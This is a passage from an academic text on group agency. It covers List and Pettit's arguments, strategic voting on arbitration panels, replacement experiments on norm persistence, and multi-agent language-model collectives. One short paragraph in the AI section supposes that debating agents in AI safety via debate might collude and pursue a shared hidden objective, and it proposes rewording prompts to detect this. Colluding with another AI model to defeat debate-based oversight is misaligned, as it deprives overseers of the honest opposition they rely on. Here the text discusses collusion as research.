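On this analysis, the phrase "depend on" in the second premise is ambiguous, and the only reading that makes the premise true has no bearing on reducibility. On the true reading, the panel's ruling depends on the votes on p and q in the sense that those votes led to it. A ruling can have that history and still consist in the members' present willingness to let it stand, just as a person's belief that it rained can come from seeing wet streets without consisting in any belief about streets. If "depend on" instead means "consist in", the premise would count against a simple reduction, but the redundant realist can deny it.

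This is a good reply, and it fits the cases that looked best for List and Pettit. In March, none of the sitting arbitrators thinks the builder owes anything, but they all stand by the January and February rulings, so they all accept the order on the panel's behalf. List and Pettit's impossibility proof does not apply here, because it assumes that members may hold any consistent set of judgments. Members who accept the same rulings on the panel's behalf are unanimous, and unanimous members with consistent views never produce a contradiction. Their willingness to let a ruling stand could also survive a change of voting rule, but the count could not.

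The theory has trouble when members have no attitude to the group's conclusion. In the distributed version of the global-warming panel, one expert judges only the emissions and the other two judge only their effect. Suppose an assistant combines their answers and publishes the forecast while all three are travelling. The panel has made a forecast, but no expert has accepted it, even weakly, because none has seen it. A redundant realist can say that the experts accepted in advance whatever the procedure would produce. That may be enough to keep the reduction, but what the experts accepted was the procedure, so the panel's belief no longer depends in a simple way on what its members think about warming. Another worry is that "letting it stand as the panel's ruling" mentions the panel. The redundant realist could try to avoid this by describing what members do instead, such as signing the order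 and declining to contradict it in later hearings.

The paper argues that the remaining conclusion, about prediction, is either false or uncontroversial. For the panel, if "facts about their members" includes the full profile and the rule, the claim is false, since these settle the verdict. If it includes only the members' own opinions on the verdict, the claim is true, but individualists have no reason to deny it. List and Pettit's claim would be both true and interesting only if some group's behaviour stayed unpredictable to someone who knew a great deal about its members and how they interact. Neither the panel nor the board is such a group. Large organisations may be, but the obstacle there could be how much an observer would have to learn, which also limits weather prediction.

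### When a new rule changes the votes

The other way to resist is to deny that anyone can vary the rule while holding the members fixed. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues this on the grounds that members are agents who respond to the rule. The paper relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle of parsimony, that nobody should credit a system with more of a mind than it takes to explain what the system does. List and Pettit also accept the principle, and they think that groups satisfy it, partly because the same members' judgments can lead to different group judgments under different rules, so something besides those judgments must explain the outcome.

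Moen answers that a member's vote need not match her judgment. Moen's example has the same structure as the builder's case. Member 2 accepts p (the builder was late) but not q (the date was binding), so she thinks he owes nothing. Under the premise-based rule, her sincere vote for p helps make him pay. If she cares most about the verdict, she will vote against p, which then fails by two votes to one, and the builder will not have to pay. Following the economist Franz Dietrich and List, Moen calls such preferences outcome-oriented. A member with reason-oriented preferences cares more about the panel's judgments on the premises. She has no motive to misreport under the premise-based rule, but she may have one under the conclusion-based rule. If Member 2 most wants the panel to endorse p, she may vote for "p and q", which she thinks false, because accepting it commits the panel to p.

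The table shows what the panel does with the same three sets of opinions as before. The last row adds a case to Moen's. Member 1 accepts everything and votes sincerely throughout.

| What Members 2 and 3 do | Premise-based rule | Conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote as they believe | Builder pays | Builder does not pay |
| Both care most about the verdict | Builder does not pay | Builder does not pay |
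| Each cares most about the premise she accepts | Builder pays | Builder pays |
| Member 2 cares most about the verdict, Member 3 about q | Builder does not pay | Builder pays |

In the second and third rows, the rule makes no difference, and Moen concludes that the members' preference orientation, rather than the rule, determines the group's judgments. This holds when Members 2 and 3 have the same orientation. In the last row their orientations differ, and the rule matters again, but it has the opposite effect from when everybody is sincere. Member 2 defeats p under the premise-based rule, while Member 3 joins Member 1 in voting for "p and q" under the conclusion-based rule. So the outcome depends on both the rule and the members' aims. The reason-oriented cases also need a special motive. A member who cared equally about both premises would gain nothing by voting for "p and q", because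 in her view the panel would then be right about one premise and wrong about the other.

Moen's point still undermines the simple way of testing a group attitude by changing the rule. Under the premise-based rule, 16 profiles lead to an order to pay, and six of these orders disappear if the panel switches to the conclusion-based rule. That count holds the members' votes fixed. Suppose instead that all three members care only about the verdict. Anyone who thinks the builder owes compensation votes for both premises, and anyone who doesn't votes against both. The builder then pays if and only if at least two members think he should, which happens in ten profiles under either rule, so the switch overturns no orders.

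The verdict survived every switch of voting rule because the members adjusted their votes to get the result they wanted. An observer might mistake this stability for a sign that the panel has a judgment of its own, independent of the rule. A change in the verdict can also be misread, since the new rule may have produced a different result from the same votes or led members to vote differently. Recounting the old ballots under the new rule shows whether the rule alone would have changed the result, but not what the panel would have decided had it worked under that rule from the start.

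Members can also take control by setting the agenda. Moen argues that whoever decides which questions the panel answers can shape the result. If Member 2 sets the agenda and wants the builder to keep his money, she can put only the question of compensation to a vote. If she wants the panel to record that he was late, she can put both premises to a vote. Better rules cannot entirely remove this problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes, every non-dictatorial voting procedure is open to manipulation, and Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgments on connected propositions. But the fact that members could manipulate a rule does not show that they do. List and Pettit suggest in their book that a group could encourage sincerity by approving of members who vote honestly, though they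 admit that this may be difficult.

Moen's agenda-setter argument has the weakness that it fits either result equally well. Moen writes that the outcome is understandable as the agenda-setter's construction "whichever way it goes". On this account, if the panel makes the builder pay, Member 2 must have cared about lateness, and if it doesn't, she must have cared about compensation. The argument therefore needs separate evidence of what she wanted, such as what she told a colleague beforehand. Without it, the claim that individuals control the outcome is no better supported than the claim that a group mind does.

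### What a strategic verdict goes on to do

Strategic voting can also make a group assert something that none of its members believe. Suppose all three arbitrators know that the builder finished late, but Members 2 and 3 think that the date was not binding. Each wants to be sure that the builder doesn't have to pay, and neither knows how the other will vote, so both vote against both premises. The panel finds that the builder finished on time. Moen argues that an observer who treats the panel as an agent will be baffled, because the evidence of lateness was plain. Individuals make mistakes too, but usually because the truth was hard to discover. To explain the panel's mistake, one has to know what its members wanted.

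This is right about how the panel came to its finding, but it leaves open what explains later events. Suppose the contract also promised a bonus for finishing on time, and the builder claims it a month later. If the arbitrators stand by their record, they will award him the bonus, although every one of them knows he was late. An observer who relied on their beliefs about the building work, or on their wish to settle the first case in a particular way, would predict that he gets nothing. An observer who relied on the panel's finding would predict correctly, and would make the same prediction if the members had misread a calendar and voted sincerely. The insincere votes are therefore just another realizer of the panel's finding, and what follows from the finding satisfies List and Spiekermann's criterion.

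But if the arbitrators vote afresh on each claim according to what they want, they may well reject the bonus on the ground that he was late. The earlier finding then explains nothing about the later decision, and the members' aims explain both. So the case against group-level explanation is strong for groups that reopen questions whenever it suits their members, and much weaker for groups whose members treat past rulings as binding. An individualist can rightly add that the members must have their own motives for honouring the record, but to know whether the builder gets his bonus, one must also know what the record contains.

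### Pettit's case that group agents are not fictions

If facts about individuals explain everything, group agents might be a convenient fiction, as Moen concludes. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three versions of this idea. On the expressive version, ascribing attitudes to a group is a metaphor. The nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin, for example, spoke of group agents only for brevity. Pettit accepts that some talk of group attitudes is metaphorical, as when journalists report what the bond market thinks. But "the panel judges that the builder owes compensation" can't be an indirect way of saying that its members think so, because two of the three think the opposite.

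On the pragmatic version, the agency belongs to one or more individuals who speak for the group. This view goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that when an assembly represents people, the voice of the majority counts as the voice of all. Pettit objects that the majority's views on different questions may be inconsistent. In the builder's case, a spokesperson who repeated the majority's view on every question would contradict himself and could not act on what he said. The group has to settle on a position that its majorities have not provided, and Pettit takes this as evidence that the position is the group's own.

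On the theoretical version, group agents are useful models that we could do without if we had a detailed enough theory of individuals. Scholars of international relations often model states as agents with beliefs and desires without thinking that a state really is one. Here Pettit relies on another idea of Dennett's, that if people can reliably interpret a system as an agent, then it is an agent, so a successful model of this kind is not a fiction. By this standard, it is easy to count as an agent, and not all realists accept it. In later work, List treats successful interpretation only as a good indication that something is an agent. Dennett's idea also doesn't help against the redundant realist, who agrees that groups have beliefs and asks only whether those beliefs add anything to facts about members.

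Pettit replies to this point with an analogy. Nobody can understand a person's behaviour by studying her neurons one at a time, because she can hold the same intention while her neurons are in different states. Likewise, a group can follow the same policy while its members' attitudes vary. Moen answers that neurons are not strategic agents, whereas an arbitrator might vote against a premise because she dislikes the conclusion. This difference is real, but an arbitrator can vote strategically only if she cares about the verdict and knows how her answers contribute to it. An expert who answers one narrow question without knowing how the panel will use her answer can no more steer the conclusion than a neuron can. The analogy therefore fits groups that divide up their work in this way better than it fits a small panel in which everyone knows the rule and wants a particular result.

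## What must a replacement experiment show to count as evidence?

A researcher can test whether a group's decision would survive a change of members by changing the members and observing the decision. But an unchanged decision is weak evidence by itself. Arbitrators who care only about the verdict can preserve it under a new voting rule by adjusting their votes, and a panel's average age can stay at sixty through several retirements without causing anything. The further requirements follow from the two conditionals in List and Menzies's definition of a cause: the effect would be present if the cause were present, and absent if the cause were absent.

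### From the two conditionals to a test

Suppose a group attitude causes some effect, as when a committee's aim causes it to spend its money in a certain way. The spending should then stay the same if the members change but the aim does not. Replacing members tests this, provided that the aim stays the same. If the spending persists, that is also evidence that the departed members' particular votes were not its cause, since those votes are gone.

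Replacing members while the aim stays in place cannot test the negative conditional, because it doesn't show what happens without the aim. The researcher also has to change the aim and check that the spending changes.

Both steps require a way to tell whether the committee has the aim without looking at its spending. If the only evidence that a company still wants to grow is that it keeps opening shops, then "it opens shops because it wants to grow" explains nothing. Sociologists who study institutions have faced this problem too. In a review of their work, Zucker (1987) writes that newer theories try to avoid earlier conceptions that were tautological, such as one that included persistence in its definition.

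It is better to put a question to the group, let it answer by its usual procedure, and only then look at the effect. Interviewing the members one by one would not solve the problem, because a group can hold a view that most of its members reject.

### An invented experiment with playground committees

This experiment and its numbers are invented. Two hundred committees of six volunteers give out small grants for playgrounds, and all of them start with the aim of repairing old playgrounds before building new ones. One random draw decides whether a committee keeps its members or has all six replaced, one after each monthly meeting, by newcomers picked at random from a waiting list. A second draw decides whether the committee then hears a talk in favour of new playgrounds and votes again on its aim, or hears a talk about something else.

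Each committee next rules on ten made-up applications, which shows the researchers its current aim. It then gets a real budget, and the researchers record the percentage it spends on repairs. For simplicity, we assume that only the talk in favour of new playgrounds changes the aim, and that it always does. Each combination has 50 committees. The table gives five possible sets of averages.

| Possible result | Same members, same aim | New members, same aim | Same members, new aim | New members, new aim |
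|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending follows the aim | 80 | 78 | 22 | 24 |
| Spending follows the people | 80 | 51 | 79 | 49 |
| Nothing changes the spending | 80 | 79 | 81 | 78 |
| The aim matters only to the original members | 80 | 50 | 22 | 48 |
| Both matter | 80 | 65 | 22 | 37 |

Only the top row supports the claim that the aim causes the spending regardless of who sits on the committee. In that row, changing the aim cuts spending on repairs by 58 points among the original members and by 54 among the newcomers, while replacing every member changes it by two points.

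In the row where nothing changes the spending, the first two figures are even closer together, at 80 and 79. A researcher who replaced the members but never changed the aim would see only those two figures and might conclude that the aim had outlasted its founders. The other two columns show that the aim had no effect on the spending and that something else kept the money on repairs.

Real results would probably look most like the bottom row, which is hard to interpret. An average of 65 could mean that all 50 committees drifted a little, or that half carried on at 80 and the other half fell to 50. If half carried on, the relation may count as realization-insensitive for List and Menzies, who require the effect to persist in only some of the nearest alternatives. The researchers should therefore decide beforehand how many committees must carry on, and report each committee's result.

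A replacement experiment also needs enough committees. Suppose the standard deviation among committees with the same treatment is about 20 points. With 50 committees in each combination, the 95 percent confidence interval for the two-point drop after replacement runs from a ten-point drop to a six-point rise. With only five in each, it runs from a drop of about 31 points to a rise of about 27. So a small experiment that finds no significant effect of replacement has not shown that the spending persists.

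The talk may also persuade the volunteers individually, so that each would now favour new playgrounds even if the committee had never voted. The new spending would then reflect six changed opinions as much as a changed aim. An experimenter could avoid this by using committees that are split three to three and have agreed to settle the aim by drawing a card. Committees that draw "repair" and those that draw "build" have the same mixture of opinions, so a difference in their spending comes from the draw and how the committee responded to it. Such committees are unusual, though, and the finding might not hold for committees with a clear majority.

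### What else could keep the spending the same

Even if the spending stays the same when the members change, the group's aim may not be the reason. If a handbook tells every volunteer to put repairs first, six strangers who each read it at home would spend the money the same way without forming a committee. The researchers can check this by giving the handbook to people who decide alone. If their average spending matches the committees', the committees have added nothing. The researchers can also look at committees that have changed their aim while the handbook stayed the same. If those committees still spend the money on repairs, they must be following the handbook.

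Newcomers may also agree with the people they replace. Sitting members often choose successors who think as they do, and people who love old playgrounds are more likely to volunteer. Random selection helps, but newcomers may still agree by chance. Suppose the waiting list is evenly divided, every newcomer votes for the aim she prefers, and a tied vote leaves the aim as it was. A completely new committee then keeps the repair aim whenever at least three of its six members favour it, which happens about 66 percent of the time. So the aim would survive in roughly 33 of 50 committees even if no newcomer gave the old aim any weight.

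Excluding the committees whose aim changed would be a mistake, because the remaining ones would be those that happened to get newcomers who favoured repairs. The most informative cases are committees that kept the old aim and spent accordingly, even though most newcomers had said beforehand that they preferred new playgrounds. In those cases the group's aim differs from the members' own preferences, so the researchers can see which of the two the spending matches.

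Written records are harder to classify. A panel that honours its past rulings needs a record of them, and that record is part of what realizes its judgment. Removing a committee's minutes to rule out a rival explanation might therefore remove its aim as well. A better check is to let the committee change its aim while keeping the old minutes on file. If the money then follows the new aim, the minutes were serving as the committee's memory, but if it follows the old minutes, they were working like the handbook.

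An outside controller could be a funder who has privately told the treasurer that only repairs will be reimbursed. Spending then stays the same whatever the committee decides, which is visible in the columns with a new aim. A funder who influences the committee's votes as well as the treasurer is harder to detect, because the aim and the spending would change together without one causing the other. To rule this out, the researchers have to change the aim themselves, at random, and make sure that the funder cannot respond.

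### Groups that lost their members one at a time

Psychologists have run replacement experiments since the early 1960s, mostly to study how traditions pass from one generation to the next. Unlike transmission chains, these experiments keep a group going while its members change. According to *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, each participant in a transmission chain typically learns from one predecessor and has no influence on that predecessor, whereas in a typical replacement experiment old and new participants overlap, and a newcomer learns from several people and can influence them in turn.

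The classic replacement experiment uses an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who watch it together influence one another's estimates of how far it moves. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) tested whether an absurd estimate would outlast the people who introduced it. MacNeil and Sherif describe the procedure in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. Participants without outside influence estimated the movement at about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell seated real participants with confederates who called out 15 or 16 inches. They then removed the confederates one at a time, filled each empty seat with a new participant, and kept replacing people after the confederates were gone. The period between two replacements counts as a generation.

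Four of Jacobs and Campbell's six conditions had plants, with two to four people in each group, one to three of them plants at the start. In the strongest, three plants sat with one real participant, so the first generation without any plants was the fourth. They expected that their strongest conditions might produce a norm that lasted undiminished, but estimates fell sharply towards 4 inches in every condition, although some exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last plant had left. The number of plants made little clear difference. They suggested that each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people who had taught him, so the exaggeration shrank with every replacement.

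MacNeil and Sherif thought the norm had collapsed because it was so extreme and so narrow. When people form a norm without plants, their estimates typically span about 7 inches, but these plants allowed hardly any variation. MacNeil and Sherif therefore ran their own experiment with groups of four male high-school students. In one condition three plants gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches, and in another they gave 15 to 21. A third condition had no plants, and the average estimate stayed between about 4 and 6 inches. The plants left one by one over three generations, and eight generations followed without them. The second column of the table is calculated from the design, assuming that the longest-serving member always left first.

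| Generation after the last plant left | Members who had heard a plant | Estimates between 9 and 15 inches, moderate norm | Estimates between 15 and 21 inches, extreme norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 83% | 28% |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 74% | 18% |
| 4 | None | 72% | 5% |
| 5 | None | 65% | 2% |
| 6 | None | 37% | 1% |
| 7 | None | 37% | 1% |
| 8 | None | 27% | 2% |

By the fourth generation, none of the students had ever heard a plant's estimates. The extreme norm had almost vanished, but nearly three-quarters of the estimates in the moderate condition still fell within the planted range, so the students were still passing that norm on. The moderate norm then lost most of its influence over the next four generations. MacNeil and Sherif conclude that a norm lasts longer the closer it is to what people would settle on without it.

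This conclusion fits their own data, but each condition had only two groups. Their explanation for the faster collapse in 1961 is less secure. Jacobs and Campbell's norm was narrower, but their participants also sat 8 feet from the light, while MacNeil and Sherif's sat 16 feet away, and distance affects how far the light seems to move.

In Weick and Gilfillan's (1971) number game, as MacNeil and Sherif report it, three players who could not communicate each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would have worked. The experimenters assigned each group an easy or a complicated procedure, then replaced one player at a time for 11 generations. Groups assigned a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation, the first with none of the original players. Groups assigned an easy procedure kept it throughout,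 although other procedures were just as easy.

The last finding looks like the better evidence of persistence, since players had no obvious reason to prefer one easy procedure to another. But the experimenters told every newcomer which procedure the group used, so their instructions worked like the volunteers' handbook. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because groups with complicated procedures also received instructions but abandoned their procedures. Perhaps people follow an instruction as long as doing so takes little effort. If so, each player could have kept to the procedure without learning anything from the others.

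The light experiments handle this rival explanation better, because newcomers learned the norm by listening to the people beside them. They also included a baseline condition with no planted participants. The norm there persisted for all eight generations, but this shows very little about the group, since newcomers would have arrived at similar estimates on their own. The planted norms are informative because newcomers would not have arrived at them independently. Some baselines remove the group altogether. Jacobs and Campbell had some participants judge the light alone, and Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, compared groups and chains with people who learned individually, either over an extended period or repeatedly.

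Planting different norms also gives a partial test of the negative conditional. In the first generation without plants, estimates averaged 11.2 inches under the moderate norm and 15.9 under the extreme one, compared with 6.0 in the first generation of the groups that never had plants. So different norms produced different estimates. By the fourth generation, however, the order had reversed, with averages of 9.9 inches for the moderate norm and 8.2 for the extreme one.

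None of these results includes a measurement of the norm apart from its effect. MacNeil and Sherif identify the norm by the range and middle of the estimates people called out, so they cannot also use it to explain those estimates. They could have asked each group before a session what it would regard as an unreasonable estimate, then checked whether the answer predicted the group's estimates.

Replacing people one at a time also favours persistence, because three experienced members can teach each newcomer. MacNeil and Sherif recall that enlisted men in the United States Army used to address officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). After the United States had been at war for about a year, only a few old-timers still did so. MacNeil and Sherif attribute the change partly to the huge influx of non-professional soldiers, but they also mention better chances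 of promotion and the lack of any similar custom in civilian life. To test how firmly a group holds an attitude, an experimenter could replace four of its six members at once.

### Whether a shared norm is a group attitude

List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes. An aggregate attitude summarises what individuals think, as an opinion poll does, and they need not know of one another. A common attitude is one that every member holds, that every member believes every other member holds, and so on. A corporate attitude belongs to the collective itself as an agent, and only corporate attitudes are group attitudes in List and Pettit's sense.

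The groups watching the light never had to reach a joint verdict or act on one. The median of their estimates is an aggregate attitude that the experimenters calculated. Since everyone spoke aloud, there may also have been a common attitude about how far the light moved, but neither kind of attitude requires a group agent.

The students may not have had a common attitude, since some may have privately seen the light move 6 inches and said 11 because they thought everybody else saw 11. List calls this a falsely attributed common attitude and notes that it can keep an unpopular custom or regime going. He expects it to be less robust than a genuine common attitude when people learn what others think. A replacement experiment could distinguish the two by asking members for a private estimate as well as a public one.

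Weick and Gilfillan's players come closer to a group agent, because they had to combine their numbers to reach a shared target. But they shared a way of coordinating, which is the role List gives to common attitudes. The game did not require the group to form several connected judgments and keep them consistent, and the experimenters set the group's only goal.

Norms can also appear where there is no group for them to belong to. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* used chains of four generations that began with short stories, such as one in which purple berries are poisonous to yellow creatures called Glerks. The results suggest that a new norm can emerge as the material passes along the chain. Fish can also pass on habits. In one experiment, researchers trained guppies to take one of two routes to food and gradually replaced them with untrained fish. According to *Fishy culture in a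 changing world*, such designs work surprisingly well in fish, possibly because fish are under strong pressure to stay with the school. A habit's survival through turnover is therefore weak evidence that a group holds an opinion.

### Treating a country as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, regard a group as a collective agent when its behavior can be predicted by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal. Their test compares a detailed model of the members with a simpler model of the group, and does not depend on anything staying the same.

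The comparison uses two translations. One, written ω, turns a change among the members into a change in the group-level agent. The other, τ, turns what the members do into a description of what the group does. A researcher can change the members, let them respond to one another until they settle, and summarise the result with τ. Or she can translate the change with ω first and work out how the group-level agent would respond. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if the two routes agree for every change to which the translation applies:

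P<sub>S(M; y)</sub>(τ(V)) = P<sub>S(M\*; ω(y))</sub>(V\*)

Here y is the change, M is the detailed model (not the group attitude M from before), and M\* is the simpler one. V and V\* are what happens in each model, S is the state or states the model settles into after the change, and P is the probability of each outcome.

A pair of programs illustrates how a group can have a goal that neither member has. In actor-critic learning, a common method of training AI systems by reward, one component (the actor) chooses whatever action the other (the critic) rates highest, and the critic tries only to predict the reward correctly, so neither aims to maximise the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple one-step case, that if one changes how actions lead to rewards, the pair changes its action exactly as a single agent maximising the reward would.

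Members can also share a goal without acting as one agent. Suppose two players both receive 2 points if they both choose "up", 1 point if they both choose "down", and nothing otherwise. If both are choosing "down", neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent choosing for both would always pick "up". Jørgensen and colleagues show that if each player just makes the best reply to the other, the pair doesn't count as one agent. So giving every member the same instruction does not guarantee that the group will act as an agent with that goal.

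They also prove that a group cannot be an agent in any interesting sense if its members never change their behaviour when circumstances change, provided that the simpler model includes everything the group is responding to. This matches the row of the playground table where nothing changes the spending.

Their main illustration is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country's citizens vote on how much the country should pollute. A citizen likes pollution by her own country up to a point and dislikes pollution in the world as a whole. The researchers reduce citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculate the pollution levels at which all the countries' votes settle. Then they try to predict those levels by treating each country as one agent with its own taste for pollution. Their baseline prediction is that the intervention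 changes nothing.

They compare three ways of voting. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting uses payments to give people a reason to report their preferences honestly. Suppose a street lamp is worth £5 to Ann but would cost each of two neighbours £2 in lost sleep. The total benefit is positive, so the lamp is built, and Ann pays £4 for the harm to her neighbours. If the lamp were worth only £3 to her, she could still get it built by claiming £5, but she would end up £1 worse off. In the simulation, citizens report their preferences in this way, and each country picks the level of pollution that is best for its citizens in total. In median voting, the country follows the middle vote. Under a random dictator, it picks one citizen at random and follows her preferences.

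| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error when treating countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

The VCG result was certain in advance, apart from estimation error. Adding up the citizens' utility functions gives a function of the same form, so a VCG country behaves exactly like one agent whose taste for pollution is the sum of its citizens' tastes. Nobody had a proof of this kind for median voting, so the median voting result is more informative.

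These figures measure how well the agent model predicts a country's response to changes among its citizens, not whether the country's choice stays the same despite them. When many citizens lose some of their taste for pollution, the country usually pollutes less, and the model succeeds if it predicts by how much. For the model to work, changes among the citizens must affect the outcome only through the country's own taste. Under VCG, reducing any citizen's taste by 0.05 has the same effect, because the total falls by the same amount. In that respect the test resembles realization-insensitivity. But the population is fixed, and the researchers alter only one of the three numbers that describe each citizen's preferences.

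The random dictator's poor score needs careful interpretation, because once the lot has been drawn, each country behaves exactly like an agent with its dictator's tastes. The score is poor because nobody can tell from the citizens' tastes who will be drawn, which also makes the baseline's error nearly four times as large as in the other two cases. The country has a goal in each round, but that goal may change from one round to the next.

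The good scores are also easier to get than they look. In the agent model, country c pollutes at the level

q<sub>c</sub> = α<sub>c</sub>/2 − δ<sub>c</sub>Q<sub>W</sub>

where Q<sub>W</sub> is total world pollution, α<sub>c</sub> reflects the country's taste for pollution, and δ<sub>c</sub> measures how far it cuts back when the total rises. The researchers first estimated δ<sub>c</sub>. They then trained a neural network to translate changes in all 1,000 citizens into five values of α<sub>c</sub>. But for any five levels of pollution, one can always choose α<sub>c</sub> = 2(q<sub>c</sub> + δ<sub>c</sub>Q<sub>W</sub>) and reproduce them exactly. So if a voting method gives a definite result for each set of tastes, some translation will fit perfectly, whether or not the countries act like agents. The low errors show that the network found a translation that also worked for 500 sets of changes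 it had not trained on. That is an achievement, but a weaker one than showing that the countries have stable preferences.

The test would be more demanding if each country's α<sub>c</sub> could depend only on its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how a country reacts when only people in other countries change, and the country's having its own preference should make a difference in that case. Jørgensen and colleagues leave such restrictions on the translation to be settled case by case. They also suggest applying the framework to groups of language-model agents, though their simulation contains none.

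## What happens when the model, prompt or number of agents in an AI collective changes?

An AI collective is a group of AI agents that interact on a shared task or decision. When a person leaves a committee, she takes her opinions, memories and skills with her. The operator of an AI collective can change these separately, for example by erasing an agent's memory or replacing its model while keeping its name, and can also start another copy of an agent. So an experimenter testing whether a collective's goal survives member substitution first has to decide what counts as a member.

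### What makes up a member

The agents in recent experiments run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model runs only when it is sent text, and it has access to earlier exchanges only if that text includes them. An agent is therefore a model together with the text and software around it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, describe each agent by its model, its role, its tools, the other agents it can contact and the tasks it starts with. The role comes from a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before any other text. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, also require an agent to have a lasting memory and the ability to act unprompted. They suggest that the individual may extend across the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its memory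 and its tools.

Here, a member is one running instance of a model with its own prompt, memory and role. Several members can share a model, as all nine agents did in each of Srinivasan and colleagues' software teams. Copies with different memories can answer the same question differently, which gives an aggregation rule a profile of answers to combine. The case for counting nine copies as one member is stronger for leanings that come from the weights, since all nine copies have them.

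| Change | What it replaces | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The weights, and with them skills and leanings | Prompt, saved memory, role, shared files |
| New prompt | The instructions, often including the goal and the role | Model, saved memory, shared files |
| Wiped or exchanged memory | The record of earlier exchanges | Model, prompt, role, shared files |
| More or fewer agents | Nothing in the remaining members, but often the division of work | Model, wording of the goal, shared files |

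Replacing a human member of a group is like changing an AI agent's model, prompt and memory together. Experimenters often change only one of these, so a report that a group's goal survived replacement means little unless we know which one changed.

### When every prompt contains the goal

Suppose six AI agents award the playground grants, and their operator has put "repair old playgrounds before building new ones" in each agent's prompt. When she moves all six to a different model, the committee still spends 80 percent of its money on repairs. That instruction, like the volunteers' handbook, is a common cause of what every member does, so the operator has learned only that both models follow instructions.

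Changing the prompts is more informative, depending on which words the operator changes. If she rewrites the tone and job titles but keeps the sentence about repairs, the common cause is still there. If she deletes that sentence and the committee still favours repairs, the goal must be somewhere else. It could be in a shared file that records an earlier decision, a procedure that binds the agents to past votes, or each agent's private memory. It could also be in the weights, if training happened to give every copy of the model a tendency to favour repairs, which would be another common cause. She can test for this by giving the same applications to a lone agent with no goal in its prompt.

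She would learn most by rewriting every prompt to favour new playgrounds while leaving the record of the committee's earlier vote alone, since the agents would then be like newcomers who disagree with the committee's aim. (If they honoured the vote anyway, most operators would call it a fault and fix it, which may be one reason to expect few examples.)

A collective might have a goal that nobody wrote into any prompt. Jørgensen and colleagues mention AI safety via debate, which works only if the AI agents really oppose each other. If the debaters colluded, they would in effect form one agent with its own objective. Neither prompt would contain that objective, so an experimenter who suspected collusion could reword both prompts and check whether the objective persisted.

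Prompts can affect how agents coordinate as well as what goals they have. According to *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), interventions that get agents to reason about one another's minds can move a group from disorder to a stable state in which the agents' goals align. An operator who rewrites a prompt but keeps the goal may therefore still break up the coordination that made the agents a collective. The group might then stop pursuing the goal even if its members' own goals haven't changed.

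The effect of an initial prompt can also persist as agents interact. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) studies language-model agents that are prompted to be altruistic or selfish, harvest to survive, and propose norms for their group. The agents tended to keep to the norm they started with. The paper's explanation is that they could not copy one another's strategies outright and could only adjust to what was in their context. The level of effort that the proposed norms called for soon changed in groups running on deepseek-r1 but hardly changed in groups running on gpt-4o. No members were replaced, so the study leaves open whether a group would pass its norm on to newcomers.

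Even if it had, the behaviour alone would not show what kept it going. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) lists three explanations for a population of agents that all contribute generously: they may be imitating one another, they may share expectations, or they may contribute strategically to earn favourable treatment. These explanations lead to different predictions when the population changes. A newcomer who imitates will pick up the habit from whoever is there, whereas a strategic agent will stop once nobody rewards it. The paper therefore recommends measuring expectations directly, much as the ten made-up applications measured the playground committees' aims.

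### A different model in the same seat

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, replaced a member of a team partway through training. Three agents, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, worked on problems by taking turns adding messages to a shared text, and the researchers trained them one after another on the results. After 20 stages, the researchers replaced the smallest model with a newer one that had 8 billion weights. Although the new model was much larger, the team's score on AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, immediately dropped by 18 percent. It then recovered gradually as training continued.

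In a separate run, Xie and colleagues adjusted the newcomer before it joined. Using 500 samples of the existing team's text, they trained it until the probabilities it gave to possible messages were close to those of the agent it would replace. This removed most of the drop, and the team finished substantially higher, with a reported gain of 27 percent on AIME24. The run is limited as a test of substitution, though, because the successor had been trained to write much as its predecessor did, which gives the team the same kind of continuity as a company that appoints only like-minded directors.

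Neither run measures a goal. A team that still aimed at the right answer but could no longer work together well would score as badly as one that had started aiming at something else. The researchers also rewarded correct answers both before and after the swap, so the reward is a common cause of the agents' aims in both periods.

In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that communicate by passing on their internal states instead of written messages. These states are long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads, and a trained interface converts them into something the receiving model can use. In a pilot study, they replaced the sender's model and kept the old interface. The percentages show how often the receiver got the right answer to mathematics problems (MATH) or chose the right next action in a simulated household (ALFWorld).

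| Task and receiving model | Original sender | No message | New sender, old interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen | 12.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| MATH, Llama | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 23.63 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| ALFWorld, Llama | 19.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

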